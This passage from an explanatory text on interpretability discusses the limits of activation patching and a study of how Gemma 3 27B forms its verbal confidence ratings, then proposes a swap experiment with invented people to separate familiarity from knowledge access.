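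The exact location is uncertain. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring recovery could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also describes such methods as sensitive to design decisions. Some studies restore five or ten neighboring layers at once, which blurs the peak. A difference in depth between two studies may therefore come partly from their settings.

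### Following the information instead of the layers

Experiments that block or swap information can establish more than a peak can. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether Gemma 3 27B, having answered a question, works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for a rating, or forms an evaluation earlier and retrieves it later.

The researchers blocked connections between tokens in a short version of the prompt. Blocking the rating position's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its access to the line break just after the answer changed up to 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer had its effect earlier, in layers 22 to 28. Information appears to pass from the answer to the line break and then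 to the rating. This is better evidence of the order of these steps than a difference between two peaks, because they interrupted each step.

In a further experiment, researchers took the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question and put them into a high-confidence one. The model's confidence rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not cause this drop, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just about the particular answer.

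Those activations also explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on the answer's probability, so the rating reflected more than how probable the answer was. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but it could also reflect how familiar the subject is or how difficult such questions usually are. A judgment made before answering may work differently, because there is no written answer to evaluate.

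The swap could still test knowledge judgments if the experimenter used invented people. The model would judge whether it can name the city where Marta Velding lives, after the experimenter replaced the activations at the end of her name with those from another person, the donor. If neither person's city appeared in training but the donor's name appeared ten times as often, a rise in J would point to familiarity. If both names appeared equally often but the model had learned only the donor's city, a rise would point to accessibility or direct access. Donors for whom the model consistently gives a wrong city could then distinguish accessibility from direct access. Swaps within the same group would show how much J changes merely because the activations came from a different person.
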